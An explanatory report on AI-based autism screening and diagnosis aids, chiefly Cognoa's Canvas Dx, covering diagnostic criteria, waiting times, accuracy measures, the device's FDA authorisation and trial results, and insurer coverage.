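# AI Screening and Remote Assessment Tools in Autism Diagnosis: Supporting or Replacing Trained Clinicians

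## How autism is diagnosed and what a tool can contribute

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition that begins in early childhood and affects how a person communicates, relates to other people and copes with change. Clinicians diagnose it from behaviour and developmental history, because no blood test, brain scan or genetic test can identify it. An assessment takes hours, and trained clinicians (health professionals who can judge behaviour against the diagnostic criteria) are scarce. Companies and university groups have responded with software that scores home videos, tracks where a toddler looks on a screen or combines questionnaire answers from parents and professionals. Nearly all of it is labelled as an aid to clinicians, though the same software could play a smaller or much larger part in the diagnosis.

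### Diagnosis from behaviour

American clinicians diagnose autism using the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It requires persistent difficulties in all three areas of social communication: back-and-forth interaction, nonverbal communication such as gaze and gesture, and relationships. It also requires at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sensation. The signs must date from early development, even if they become obvious only later. They must also impair everyday life and must not be better explained by intellectual disability or general developmental delay. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, describes the same two groups of difficulties but does not require a set number from each.

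A short recording can show only part of the evidence needed to diagnose autism. It may show that a child does not turn when her father calls her name, but a clinician has to ask and test to find out whether she responded to it a year ago, how she manages at nursery, and whether she hears well.

Penner, Senman and colleagues (2023), in *Concordance of Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder Made by Pediatricians*, describe a full assessment by a specialist team in Toronto. A developmental paediatrician, a psychologist and a psychometrist (a specialist in giving standardised tests) saw each child. They ran a structured play observation and a developmental test, interviewed the parents, took a family history and examined the child physically. If they needed more information, the paediatrician contacted a teacher or daycare worker. The team then met to discuss the findings and recorded a decision.

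Autism assessments often use two instruments. The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, second edition (ADOS-2), is a semi-structured play session in which the examiner sets up situations likely to bring out social behaviour, then codes what the child does using detailed rules. The codes are added up into separate scores for social difficulties and repetitive behaviour. The Autism Diagnostic Interview–Revised (ADI-R) is a structured interview with a parent that covers the child's history, which a play session cannot show. According to *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (2025), the ADI-R takes two to two and a half hours to give and score, while the ADOS-2 takes 60 to 90 minutes or longer and must be done in person. Both require formal in-person training and continued practice to keep scoring reliable. Some of the paper's authors work for Cognoa, which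 sells a quicker tool, so they have a reason to emphasise these demands. Even so, a clinician who uses both instruments has spent three or four hours before any developmental testing.

Neither score determines the diagnosis. Under the ADOS-2 manual, clinical judgement takes precedence over the instrument's own classification, and clinicians draw on much that they could not write down. *Clinical correlates of diagnostic certainty in children and youths with Autistic Disorder* describes this as implicit knowledge of how autism presents, and cites earlier work in which clinicians' certainty correlated only modestly with the number of symptoms.

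The clinician must also work out what else might explain the child's behaviour, and this differential diagnosis takes up much of the job. Klaiman, White and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Clinician Certainty in Diagnosing Autism Spectrum Disorder in 16–30-Month-Olds*, analysed data on 496 toddlers whom experts assessed at six American specialist centres. The experts judged 262 of them not autistic, but 216 of those had some other delay or condition, most often in language or general development. Of the 234 autistic toddlers, 129 had a further developmental condition. A tool that reports only "autism" or "not autism" would therefore have missed another delay or condition in most of these toddlers.

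### Waiting times

The main argument for automation is the long wait for assessment. The National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026) reports that 294,792 people in England had an open referral for suspected autism in June 2026, up 15% in a year. That percentage may be too high because, according to the National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times November 2025* (2025), one provider, Birmingham Community Healthcare, submitted no data between June and September 2025, which would have lowered the earlier total. The same bulletin put the average wait at over 16 months. By the following summer, it had reached three years in some areas.

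England's health guidance body, NICE, recommends no more than 13 weeks between referral and a first appointment. NHS England counted 270,701 open referrals in March 2026, of which 89.7% had been open for at least 13 weeks. Of those, 3.7% had had a first appointment within 13 weeks. A decision on diagnosis comes some time after the first appointment, and health minister Zubir Ahmed confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder and Autism* (2025) that no standard exists for the time from referral to diagnosis.

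American figures are older and less complete. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* reports that the median wait for a first appointment at Missouri's specialist centres rose from 143 days in the 2022 fiscal year to 217 in 2023 for children under five, and from 221 days to 306 for older children. The paper also reports waiting lists of several years elsewhere in the country. Specialist centres carry out nearly all evaluations, and less than 1% take place in primary care. American children receive a diagnosis at nearly five on average, although clinicians can often make one at 18 to 24 months.

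A tool shortens the wait for diagnosis only if it relieves the step that causes the delay. If every child the software flags still needs the same four hours with a specialist, the wait stays the same, and a tool that leads to more referrals will lengthen it. Tools save more time when they let a less specialised clinician complete some of the assessments or let a specialist finish sooner, but a wrong result also does more damage in these uses.

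A second argument for these tools is consistency. *Feasibility of a 2-minute eye-tracking protocol* presents technology as a way to reduce reliance on the experience and confidence of individual professionals. The value of this depends on how much clinicians disagree.

Besides automation, another possible response to long waits is to offer support before diagnosis. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) argues that the British system has made diagnosis the main gateway to help that people could receive earlier, and recommends support according to need before, during and after assessment. A long wait would still be bad under such a system, but it would do a child less harm. The review also warns that an inaccurate diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment and hide other conditions, which is a reason not to pursue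 speed at the expense of accuracy.

### Seven roles for a tool

The table sets out the parts that a tool might play, roughly in order of how much weight each puts on its output.

| Role | What the tool does | What follows from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Training clinicians | Gives them cases to practise on and compare | No child's result depends on it directly |
| Screening | Picks out, usually from children with no diagnosis in view, those who need a full assessment | A missed child may never join the queue; a false alarm uses up an assessment |
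| Ordering a waiting list | Moves some referred children ahead of others | A child placed too low waits longer but still sees a clinician |
| Collecting data remotely | Records behaviour and history for a clinician who is not in the room | The clinician may never learn what the recording left out |
| Aiding a specialist | Adds a score to a full assessment | The specialist has plenty of other evidence with which to overrule it |
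| Aiding a trained non-specialist | Adds a score to a shorter assessment by someone with less experience | The clinician has less to set against a wrong score |
| Deciding alone | Gives the diagnosis | Nobody catches the error before the family hears it |

The order is only rough, because a screening test that wrongly reassures parents could easily do more harm than an inaccurate score shown to an experienced specialist.

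A tool that aids either kind of clinician is a diagnostic aid, which means the clinician weighs its result with other evidence. American rules require the label of such a device to state that it is not a stand-alone diagnostic, according to the clearance record reproduced in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026). But the clinician may not actually weigh the result. People tend to accept a machine's output over their own contrary evidence, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and a busy doctor with little experience of autism has more reason than most to do this. An aid can then decide the case in practice while its label stays the same. This is one form of scope creep, in which a tool's role widens beyond the one its makers gathered evidence for. A regulator can also widen the role openly, by authorising new ages, users or settings.

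So the evidence has to match the role the tool will play. To find out what a tool adds to a non-specialist's judgment, for instance, researchers need the clinician's own opinion as well as the tool's result. In *Eye-Tracking Biomarkers and Autism Diagnosis in Primary Care*, primary care clinicians recorded a diagnosis and how certain they were of it, and psychologists with expertise in autism provided the reference diagnosis. A trial that compares only the software with the experts cannot show whether the software helped the primary care clinician.

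### Measures of accuracy

Researchers judge a tool against a reference standard, which in autism is usually the diagnosis of expert clinicians. Sensitivity is the share of autistic children the tool marks positive, and specificity is the share of non-autistic children it marks negative. Parents will ask how likely a given result is to be right, and answering them requires two other figures: the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative results that are correct.

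The predictive values depend on how common autism is among the children tested. Writing *p* for that proportion:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Take a test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and give it to 10,000 children in each of three settings.

| Autistic children in the group | Correct positives | False positives | Missed autistic children | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
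|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 255 | 1,455 | 45 | 15% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 4,250 | 750 | 750 | 85% | 85% |
| 70% | 5,950 | 450 | 1,050 | 93% | 71% |

The top row is close to the general population of American children, among whom about one in 31 eight-year-olds has an autism diagnosis. In that row, six in seven positive results are false alarms. The negative predictive value is very high largely because 97% of the children were not autistic to begin with, so a negative result tells parents little new. The lower rows resemble specialist clinics, where experts diagnosed autism in 47% of the toddlers in Klaiman and colleagues' study and 68% of the children in Penner's. In the last row, a positive result is fairly reliable, but nearly three in ten negative results are wrong.

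These figures are realistic for a tool. Innolitics' record of EarliPoint, an eye-tracking device, lists 80.2% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity. A predictive value from a specialist clinic is almost useless for judging how the same device would perform in routine screening of every two-year-old.

Sensitivity and specificity can also vary between settings. A study that compares children who have very marked signs with typically developing children will make almost any test look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out the ambiguous cases. Some tools return an indeterminate result for a share of children. If the developers calculate accuracy only from the remaining children, the figures mean little without the determinate rate, which is the share of children who got a definite answer.

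### How sure the experts are

All of these measures are calculated as if the reference standard were always correct. Klaiman and colleagues examined how sure experts were of their diagnoses, using data from a trial of an eye-tracking device. Fifteen experienced clinicians, all trained to research standard on the ADOS-2, rated their certainty after each diagnosis. They were certain, meaning 81% to 100% sure, for 348 of the 496 toddlers (70.2%). The rate ranged from 56% to 88% across centres, but the lowest was at the smallest centre, which had only 32 children, so chance may account for some of the spread.

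Klaiman and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier result from three university clinics. Clinicians there had assessed 478 children, whose average age was three and a half, and were completely certain of their diagnosis for 59% of them.

Clinicians were still fairly sure about many of the cases in the uncertain third. In the later study, they were 61% to 80% sure in two-thirds of the uncertain cases, just below the cutoff, and 60% sure or less for about one toddler in ten. In the earlier study, another 31% of diagnoses were "somewhat certain". Clinicians can also be sure of a diagnosis that is wrong.

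Klaiman and colleagues found that clinicians were most certain when a child's ADOS-2 social score was very low (0 to 2) or high (16 to 21). For scores between 4 and 13, the estimated chance that a clinician was certain of the diagnosis dropped below 70%. Clinicians who doubted an autism diagnosis most often cited mild or inconsistent signs. A second opinion from software would be most welcome in these uncertain cases, but there is no firm diagnosis to test it against.

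Penner and colleagues measured how often clinicians disagree about an autism diagnosis. Seventeen general paediatricians, most without extra training in autism, assessed 106 children under five and a half. A specialist team assessed the same children within four weeks, without knowing the paediatrician's view. The paediatrician and the team agreed on 76% of the children. The kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is usually read as moderate agreement. The team agreed with 89% of the paediatricians' autism diagnoses, but with only 60% of their decisions to rule autism out.

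The paediatricians missed 18 of the 72 children the specialist team considered autistic, and would have told eight of those families that their child was not autistic. They identified an estimated 92% of the autistic children who did not yet speak, compared with 66% of those who did. The study required a yes or no answer, which makes the paediatricians look slightly less accurate than they would be in practice. Of the seven children they wrongly judged autistic, they would have diagnosed one and referred five to a specialist. The specialist team was no more than somewhat certain in 19% of cases.

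*Autism in Preschoolers* (Westman Andersson, Miniscalco and Gillberg, 2013), a smaller and older study, had similar results. It compared individual clinicians' first judgements of 34 young children with the final team diagnosis and found moderate agreement, with more disagreement about girls. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Stability of the Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Phenotype* (Pierce, Gazestani and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,269 toddlers first evaluated between 12 and 36 months and put the stability of an autism diagnosis at 0.84. Most early diagnoses therefore last, although some of those that last may be mistaken.

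Most of this evidence comes from expert centres, so it probably shows the system near its best. The British review raised "strong concerns about consistency and quality" in private providers' assessments, according to The Lowdown's *Stronger controls on private providers of autism and ADHD services needed* (2026).

Uncertainty in the reference standard, expert diagnosis, limits the accuracy any tool can demonstrate. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* describes this as an upper limit on measured performance. For example, if experts are wrong about one child in ten, a flawless test would disagree with them about those children and score 90%. A test that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the experts' errors, would score 86%. But the errors may well be related. Software trained on experts' diagnoses can repeat their mistakes, and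 its close agreement with them then makes it look more accurate than it is.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using more experts. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, a second specialist reviewed each case without knowing the first one's conclusion, and a third settled disagreements by majority. This guards against one specialist's unusual judgment, but not against mistakes shared by the whole profession.

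### The dispute over the definition

Some researchers think the profession has made such a mistake. In *Has Autism Spectrum Disorder Lost its Meaning Leading to Misdiagnosis?*, the developmental psychologist Uta Frith (2026) argues that successive revisions of the criteria have broadened autism so much that the word no longer refers to one condition. Asperger disorder, added in 1994, brought in people with good language and no intellectual disability. DSM-5 then allowed clinicians to count past symptoms and stated that learned strategies may mask symptoms. Frith writes that if masking can account for a complete absence of symptoms, the threshold for diagnosis could in theory fall to zero.

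Frith concludes that people diagnosed with autism early and those diagnosed late form two groups with no common core, and that many in the later group may have something other than autism. Her evidence is that diagnoses have risen unevenly. British prevalence went from 4 in 10,000 in a 1966 survey to 1 in 57 in recent data on schoolchildren. In Sweden, the share of autistic people with an intellectual disability fell from 55.8% in 2001 to 6.7% in 2020. Boys outnumber girls by about three to one among those diagnosed before 15, but the ratio approaches one to one after that age. Genetic studies link later diagnosis more strongly with ADHD, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Frith wants clinicians to give more weight to careful, objective observation.

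The National Autistic Society's *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026) attributes the rise in autism diagnoses to better awareness. The charity calls proposed subtypes of autism entirely theoretical, says clinicians abandoned earlier subtypes because they were inaccurate, and fears that new ones would put people's support at risk. It also says a specialist team must agree before anyone receives a diagnosis. This offers some protection, but the protection is limited because such teams are unsure about one child in five.

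Frith had made a similar case in a magazine interview earlier in the year, and autistic writers responded then. Hugill, an autistic professor, drew on his own experience to reject the claim in *The autism spectrum has not collapsed*. *Responding to Psychologist Uta Frith* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) went further and denied that autism can be quantified at all, an objection that would count against every scoring tool as much as against Frith. Whitehouse, Uljarevic and Trembath (2026) partly agree with Frith, asking in *As definition of autism expands* whether the wider category draws attention away from the people with the greatest needs.

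Awareness alone does not explain the unevenness Frith points out, but her own inference is also uncertain. If clinicians overlooked girls for decades, we would expect a surge in late diagnoses among women. Frith replies that early diagnoses of girls should then have risen too, and that they have not. This is a fair challenge, but girls whose signs are subtle at age three could still be missed at that age even as awareness grows. The genetic findings fit both readings, since autistic people may also have ADHD or depression.

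The dispute matters less for tools aimed at young children, because the children they assess would mostly belong to Frith's early-diagnosed group, in which she thinks the core features are still recognisable. It would directly affect a test for teenagers or adults, because the developers would have to decide whose diagnoses to train it on.

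## Canvas Dx and the first US authorisation of an autism diagnosis aid

Canvas Dx is a test for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parents or doctors are worried about their development. Its maker, the Californian company Cognoa, offers it mainly to paediatricians and family doctors, who rarely diagnose autism themselves. On 2 June 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised the sale of the test, then called the Cognoa ASD (autism spectrum disorder) Diagnosis Aid. It was the first autism diagnosis aid the FDA had authorised.

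### From questionnaires to a result

After a doctor prescribes the test, a parent answers 18 or 21 questions in a phone app, depending on the child's age, and uploads two home videos of the child playing or talking, each between 90 seconds and five minutes long. An analyst watches both videos and answers 33 questions about a child under four, or 28 about an older one. The doctor meets the child and parent, in person or by video call, and answers the last 13 or 15 questions.

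*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian et al., 2022), which reports Cognoa's main trial, gives median times of about five minutes for the parent's part and 11 for the analyst's. Doctors estimated that theirs took ten. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cognoa, and another, Dennis Wall, founded it.

Human analysts answer about half the questions, so the device depends partly on expert judgement. In the trial, each analyst had at least a master's degree in a relevant field and five years' experience with autistic children, and had passed a test on unfamiliar videos. In its review of the device, *Digital Health Technologies*, the insurer BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina calls the analysts "lightly trained", which does not fit these requirements. Megerian and colleagues want later versions to rely less on analysts, but a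 version without them would need its own trial.

The algorithm combines the 64 answers using gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts a child by a series of answers, such as whether she points things out to other people or plays pretend games, and assigns a number at the end. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting builds many in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. Cognoa's developers trained the original model on the records of thousands of children whom clinicians had assessed with standard instruments.

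The software compares the sum, a single score, with two thresholds. A score above the upper threshold gives "Positive for ASD" and one below the lower threshold gives "Negative for ASD". For scores in between, the software withholds a classification, which computer scientists call abstention. The output was originally "No Result", which Cognoa now calls "Indeterminate".

Moving the thresholds further apart makes the definite results more accurate but means fewer children get one. Cognoa and the FDA agreed that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct, and the developers tuned the thresholds to meet those minimums. The minimum for positive results was low, since a device could have passed even if one in three of its positive results was wrong. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the company also had to measure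 how many children got no result, but the trial's objectives set no limit on that number.

### The De Novo authorisation and its conditions

Cognoa used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market. When the FDA grants such a request, it creates a new device type and writes rules for it. Later makers can then apply for 510(k) clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent. The new type here is the "pediatric Autism Spectrum Disorder diagnosis aid", defined in section 882.1491 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It is available only on prescription and must meet four "special controls":

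- Clinical testing must show that the device performs as intended under the expected conditions of use. It must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values against a reference diagnosis.
- The maker must verify the software, analyse its hazards, describe the algorithm in detail and assess threats to its security.
- A usability assessment must show that the intended users can operate the device safely and correctly.
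- The label must explain each output, summarise the clinical testing, describe how the maker chose the cut-off values and state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

None of these controls sets a minimum accuracy or limits the share of children who get no result. They also don't require a trial to test whether using the device improves doctors' diagnoses. In a *Digital Mental Health* review of authorised products, Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues (2026) advise clinicians to treat FDA authorisation as permission to sell a product and not as evidence that it works. In 2018, Cognoa announced that its app was a Class II diagnostic device, three years before the FDA made that classification. The announcement confused some autism researchers, according to The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises questions, concerns* (2021).

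The authorisation covers "healthcare providers" in general, but the label carries a warning that the device is for professionals trained and qualified to interpret a behavioural assessment and diagnose autism. Cognoa (2025) promotes the device as the first authorised aid that "enables primary care clinicians to deliver an autism evaluation". A paediatrician may be legally qualified to diagnose autism but have little practice at it. The marketing is consistent with the label only if such a doctor counts as trained, and the authorisation does not define how much training is enough.

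The FDA also warned that results may be unreliable for children with conditions that would have kept them out of the trial:

- suspected hallucinations, or an earlier diagnosis of childhood-onset schizophrenia
- deafness or blindness
- a physical impairment that affects the use of the hands
- major dysmorphic features (marked differences in facial or bodily form), or exposure before birth to substances that cause birth defects, as in fetal alcohol syndrome
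- genetic conditions such as Rett syndrome or fragile X syndrome
- microcephaly (an unusually small head)
- epilepsy or seizures
- known or suspected neglect
- a brain defect or injury that required surgery or long-term medication

These exclusions removed some of the children a paediatrician is most likely to worry about, since epilepsy and fragile X syndrome are much more common among autistic children. The trial also required functional English at home and a parent with a smartphone.

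### The trial of 425 children

Cognoa ran the trial at 14 sites in six states between August 2019 and June 2020. It enrolled 711 children with a developmental concern but no autism diagnosis. Families and doctors completed all the device's inputs for 585 of them, and 425 of those children also saw a specialist. The pandemic closed nine of the sites, and Megerian and colleagues estimate that it prevented about 100 specialist visits. The children who finished resembled the full group in age, sex and family background, but BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina criticises the trial for not analysing how the missing 40% might have changed the results.

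Fifteen primary care doctors completed the clinician questionnaire. They did not see the device's result, and the trial did not compare their diagnoses with those of the specialists, so it could not show what the software adds to a doctor's judgement.

In 21% of cases, the first reviewing specialist disagreed with the specialist who had examined the child. When a third specialist decided these cases, they sided with the reviewer 57% of the time. This means that in about one case in eight, the panel overruled the only specialist who had met the child.

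The table compares the device's results with the panel's decisions.

| Device result | Autistic | Not autistic | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| All | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The device gave a definite result for 135 of 425 children (32%), and 119 of those results were correct. Cognoa's headline sensitivity of 98% (63 of 64) excludes the 58 autistic children who got no definite result. Of all 122 autistic children, 52% received a correct positive. Specificity was 79% (56 of 71) among non-autistic children with a definite result, but only 18% of all 303 non-autistic children received a correct negative.

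Megerian and colleagues also report the lower percentages, but mistakenly present them as the sensitivity and specificity the device would have had without abstention. The calculation counts every missing result as an error, whereas an algorithm forced to choose would have classified some of those children correctly. The percentages instead show how much of the diagnostic work the device completed.

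Accuracy also varied by sex and age. A positive result was correct for 51 of 58 boys but 12 of 20 girls. Much of this gap arises because a smaller share of the girls with a definite result were autistic, but a doctor should still trust a girl's positive result less. Megerian and colleagues found no difference by sex because the confidence intervals overlapped, but the trial was too small to rule one out. Among children under three, the device wrongly gave a positive result to 10 of the 30 non-autistic children for whom it reached a result, compared with 5 of 41 among older children.

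### What abstention gains and costs

If the device had to guess in ambiguous cases, doctors might believe the guess. When it abstains instead, the doctor learns that the answers do not support a confident prediction and that the child needs further assessment. Cognoa presents abstention as a safety measure, and very few autistic children received a negative result, which supports this. The device was also never meant to settle every case; Sharief Taraman, then Cognoa's chief medical officer, told The Transmitter that it would let paediatricians diagnose some of the children who would otherwise wait for a specialist.

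The drawback is that two in three families complete the test without getting a result and still have to join the queue for the further standardised testing that the FDA recommends. They learn little from the test, because 20% of the children with no result were autistic, compared with 29% of the whole group. Matthew Goodwin, who directs a computational behavioural science laboratory at Northeastern University, was also concerned that care could be delayed if parents did not seek another evaluation.

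The trial data give little support to Megerian and colleagues' argument that the device withholds a result when a child's presentation is complex. They note that 91% of the children without a result had at least one neurodevelopmental disorder, but so did 90% of those with a definite result, because nearly every child in the trial had one. The device also gave no result for 26 of the 40 children in whom specialists found no condition. It was often unable to classify children whom a specialist found straightforward. Specialists were completely certain of their diagnosis for 64% of the autistic children without a result and 71% of those with a correct positive result, a difference that chance could easily produce.

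How many referrals the device saves depends on what the doctor does with each result. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's review describes two possibilities and complains that nobody has said which is intended. Applied to the trial's figures, they look like this:

| How the doctor uses the device | Children spared a specialist assessment | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts negative results and refers all other children | 57 (13%) | 1 autistic child missed |
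| Accepts both positive and negative results | 135 (32%) | 1 autistic child missed, 15 children wrongly diagnosed |

Megerian and colleagues suggest that reducing referrals by a third could shorten waits significantly. Only the bottom row reaches that reduction, because it accepts positive results without a specialist's confirmation. The doctor could catch some of the 15 errors only if she had good evidence of her own. More caution about positive results brings the reduction closer to 13%.

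Stephen Sheinkopf, a psychiatry researcher then at Brown University, thought the device would work better as a second-level screening tool for children who have already raised concern. Catherine Lord, who helped create the ADOS, feared it "may cause more harm than help". Both commented in 2021, before the full trial report was published, but that report contains no evidence on how doctors would use the results.

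### Why the FDA accepted the errors

The FDA concluded that the device's probable benefits outweighed its risks, and it relied partly on the label to limit the harm from wrong results. The label tells doctors that a child with a negative result may still develop autism. It also reminds them to consider a child's clinical presentation and base any diagnosis on the DSM-5 criteria.

A reminder helps a doctor who can recognise the error, but a doctor who could reliably do that using the DSM-5 criteria would have little need for the device. These false positives were also hard to recognise. All 15 children had another developmental condition, and in five cases one of the specialists had also judged the child autistic. In the Toronto study by Penner and colleagues, general paediatricians agreed with a specialist team on only 76% of children.

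In Cognoa's usability study, primary care doctors logged in to the clinician portal in a simulated setting, found the warnings, completed a questionnaire and looked up results. A moderator asked them to interpret each kind of output and explain what they would do if it matched or contradicted their own impression of the child. All of them described the outputs correctly and understood that the device does not provide a stand-alone diagnosis. The study showed that doctors understood the label, but not what they would actually do in a short appointment with an anxious family when the software returns a positive result and they are unsure. Automation bias can affect even people who know the software may be wrong.

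The FDA also reasoned that children wrongly treated for autism might still benefit from the treatment. This argument has some merit, because none of the 15 children was developing typically, and many children with other delays need similar help with language and behaviour. In 2025, 14.5% of public spending on applied behaviour analysis (ABA), the main behavioural therapy for autism, went to people with other conditions, according to a toolkit for state programmes from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

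But the trial ended with the diagnosis, so it provides no evidence about how any child fared in treatment. A child with a language disorder may need speech therapy more than many hours of ABA, and the FDA lists inappropriate treatment and delayed diagnosis of another condition among the risks. The same argument could also be used to excuse 50 false positives as easily as 15. It is a stronger argument for the British review's proposal to offer support according to need.

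The agency also compared the average American age at diagnosis, 4.3 years, with an average of 2.8 years in the trial, and treated the difference as a likely benefit of the device. But Cognoa recruited only children under six, which excludes all later diagnoses from the trial's average. The autistic children in the trial were just under three on average, and specialists diagnosed them at about that age without the device. Most of the apparent gain comes from the choice of children. To measure any real gain, researchers would have to compare the time to diagnosis in clinics with and without Canvas Dx.

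### Changes since 2021

In 2023, Cognoa adjusted the algorithm's thresholds so that more children would get a definite result. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that this left the device's accuracy and intended use unchanged. Albitar and colleagues searched the FDA's records up to 14 May 2026 and list only two authorisations for the product, from 2021 and 2025, so Cognoa made the change without a new authorisation. US rules allow this unless a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing which children get a definite result seems close to that limit.

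The clearance that the FDA (2025) issued in April 2025 deals with such changes in advance. It approves a predetermined change control plan, under which Cognoa can make three kinds of update without another application:

- move the decision thresholds
- retrain the model on new data, using the same inputs
- add new questions for the parent, analyst or doctor, provided they need no separate test

Each update must pass checks set out in the plan, and Cognoa cannot use the plan to add older children or change the device's purpose. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for the application. Its summary repeats the figures from the original trial and gives an impossible confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the share of definite results, which was estimated at 32%.

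Such plans are useful because an algorithm fixed in 2021 would become less accurate as referral patterns change, and requiring a full application for every improvement would discourage companies from making any. But a doctor can no longer assume that published accuracy figures describe the version in use. Retraining will also reinforce the device's mistakes if doctors accept its positive results and Cognoa then uses their diagnoses as training data. The company can avoid this by retraining only on diagnoses made without the device, but the public summary does not specify whether the plan requires that.

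Besides *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, which tried the device within a training programme for primary care clinicians, two studies give an idea of how it performs after authorisation. In *An analysis of the real world performance of an artificial intelligence based autism diagnostic* (2025), Salomon and colleagues, including Cognoa's founder, examined data from 254 prescriptions. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* reports that 63% of the children in their study got a definite answer. Sensitivity was 99.1% and specificity 81.6%, while 92.4% of positive and 97.6% of negative results were correct. These percentages imply about 110 correct positives, nine false positives, 40 correct negatives and one missed autistic child.

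The reliability of these figures depends on who made the reference diagnoses, and the review's summary does not identify them. If the prescribing doctors made the diagnoses after seeing the device's results, some of the agreement would reflect their trust in the device. Diagnoses from independent specialists who had not seen the results would be much stronger evidence. Until this is clear, the study is better evidence of how often the device gives a result than of how accurate those results are.

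The other study, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, November 2026), tried the device with 28 consecutive children in a specialist clinic at Children's National Hospital in Washington, DC. Each child saw a developmental paediatrician for about an hour, and 19 received an autism diagnosis. Of the device's 22 definite results, 20 matched the specialist's conclusion, but the specialists could see the device's result before they decided. Because there were so few non-autistic children, the confidence interval for specificity runs from 38% to 96%.

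| | Megerian and colleagues | Salomon and colleagues | Resnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 425 | 254 | 28 |
| Share with a definite result | 32% | 63% | 79% |
| Autistic children among those with a definite result | 47% | about 69% | 77% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Specificity | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| Positive results that were correct | 81% | 92% | 94% |
| Negative results that were correct | 98% | 98% | 80% |

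Positive results appear to have become more reliable since the trial, mainly because the groups tested since then included a higher proportion of autistic children. Specificity has barely changed. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, 91% of positive results would have been correct in a group where 69% of children were autistic. A paediatrician whose patients resemble those in the trial can still expect about one positive result in five to be wrong. The mix of children may also have contributed, along with the new thresholds, to the rise in definite results, since Megerian and colleagues had predicted fewer abstentions in groups with more autistic children.

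The clinic study offers a little evidence on what specialists gain from the device. Four of the six participating clinicians answered a survey, and all four said they would consider continuing to use it. One valued seeing videos of children at home before meeting the family. Another said the device confirmed an impression already formed without necessarily changing the decision, and thought it might help less specialised clinicians more.

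### Likelihood tiers within "Indeterminate"

Resnik and colleagues also say that when the result is indeterminate, the report doctors receive now rates the child's likelihood of autism as low, moderate or high. Cognoa set the boundaries using data on 261 children, 27% of whom were autistic. Specialists had diagnosed autism in 5% of the low group, 25% of the moderate group and 35% of the high group.

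The low category reduces the chance of autism from about one in four to one in 20. The moderate category leaves that chance almost unchanged, and the high category raises it only slightly. Nearly two-thirds of the children in the high category were not autistic, but a busy doctor could easily take "high" to mean that autism is probable. The clinic study does not show how well the tiers work, because only six children had an indeterminate result and the study reports them inconsistently. It puts four children in the high category but then states that "both" high cases were autistic.

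Neither the 2021 decision nor the 2025 clearance mentions the tiers. Each lists three outputs, and a new set of categories is not among the three changes the control plan permits. The clinic used the tiers between May and September 2025, when no other authorisation existed. The FDA may have seen them in unpublished parts of Cognoa's application, or Cognoa may regard them as supporting information rather than a new output, but no published clearance covers them. The tiers also partly defeat the purpose of abstention, because a doctor who reads "indeterminate, high" has received a weak positive when the device was supposed to give neither a positive nor a negative result.

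### Insurers and access to therapy

In the United States, an autism diagnosis often determines whether an insurer will pay for therapy, so a positive Canvas Dx result can have more influence than intended under the device's label. Insurers decide separately whether to pay for the test and whether to accept its result as grounds for treatment.

Many insurers will not pay for the test, but some do. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina considers it investigational and not medically necessary, because no study has shown that using it improves children's health. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas (2025) calls it "experimental, investigational and/or unproven". Open Minds' *Highmark Covers Cognoa Autism Diagnostic Tool For Commercial Members* describes Highmark as the first commercial insurer to cover the test, and DistilINFO reports that Highmark also pays for the doctor's time. Cognoa (2024)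 announced that Wyoming had become the first state to cover the device under Medicaid, in a policy that "empowers Wyoming healthcare professionals to diagnose autism with Canvas Dx". An insurer that pays for the test is not committed to funding therapy based on a positive result.

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's rules show how an insurer can prevent Canvas Dx from deciding a diagnosis. Its *Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA)* (2025) requires a diagnosis from a licensed clinician and a core team that includes medical, behavioural and speech specialists. At least one of ten listed instruments must also confirm the diagnosis. Canvas Dx is not on the list, and a separate policy from the insurer classes it as investigational. Under these rules, a positive Canvas Dx result may prompt a full assessment but cannot replace one. The list is not very strict, however, because it includes the M-CHAT,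 a short screening questionnaire for parents.

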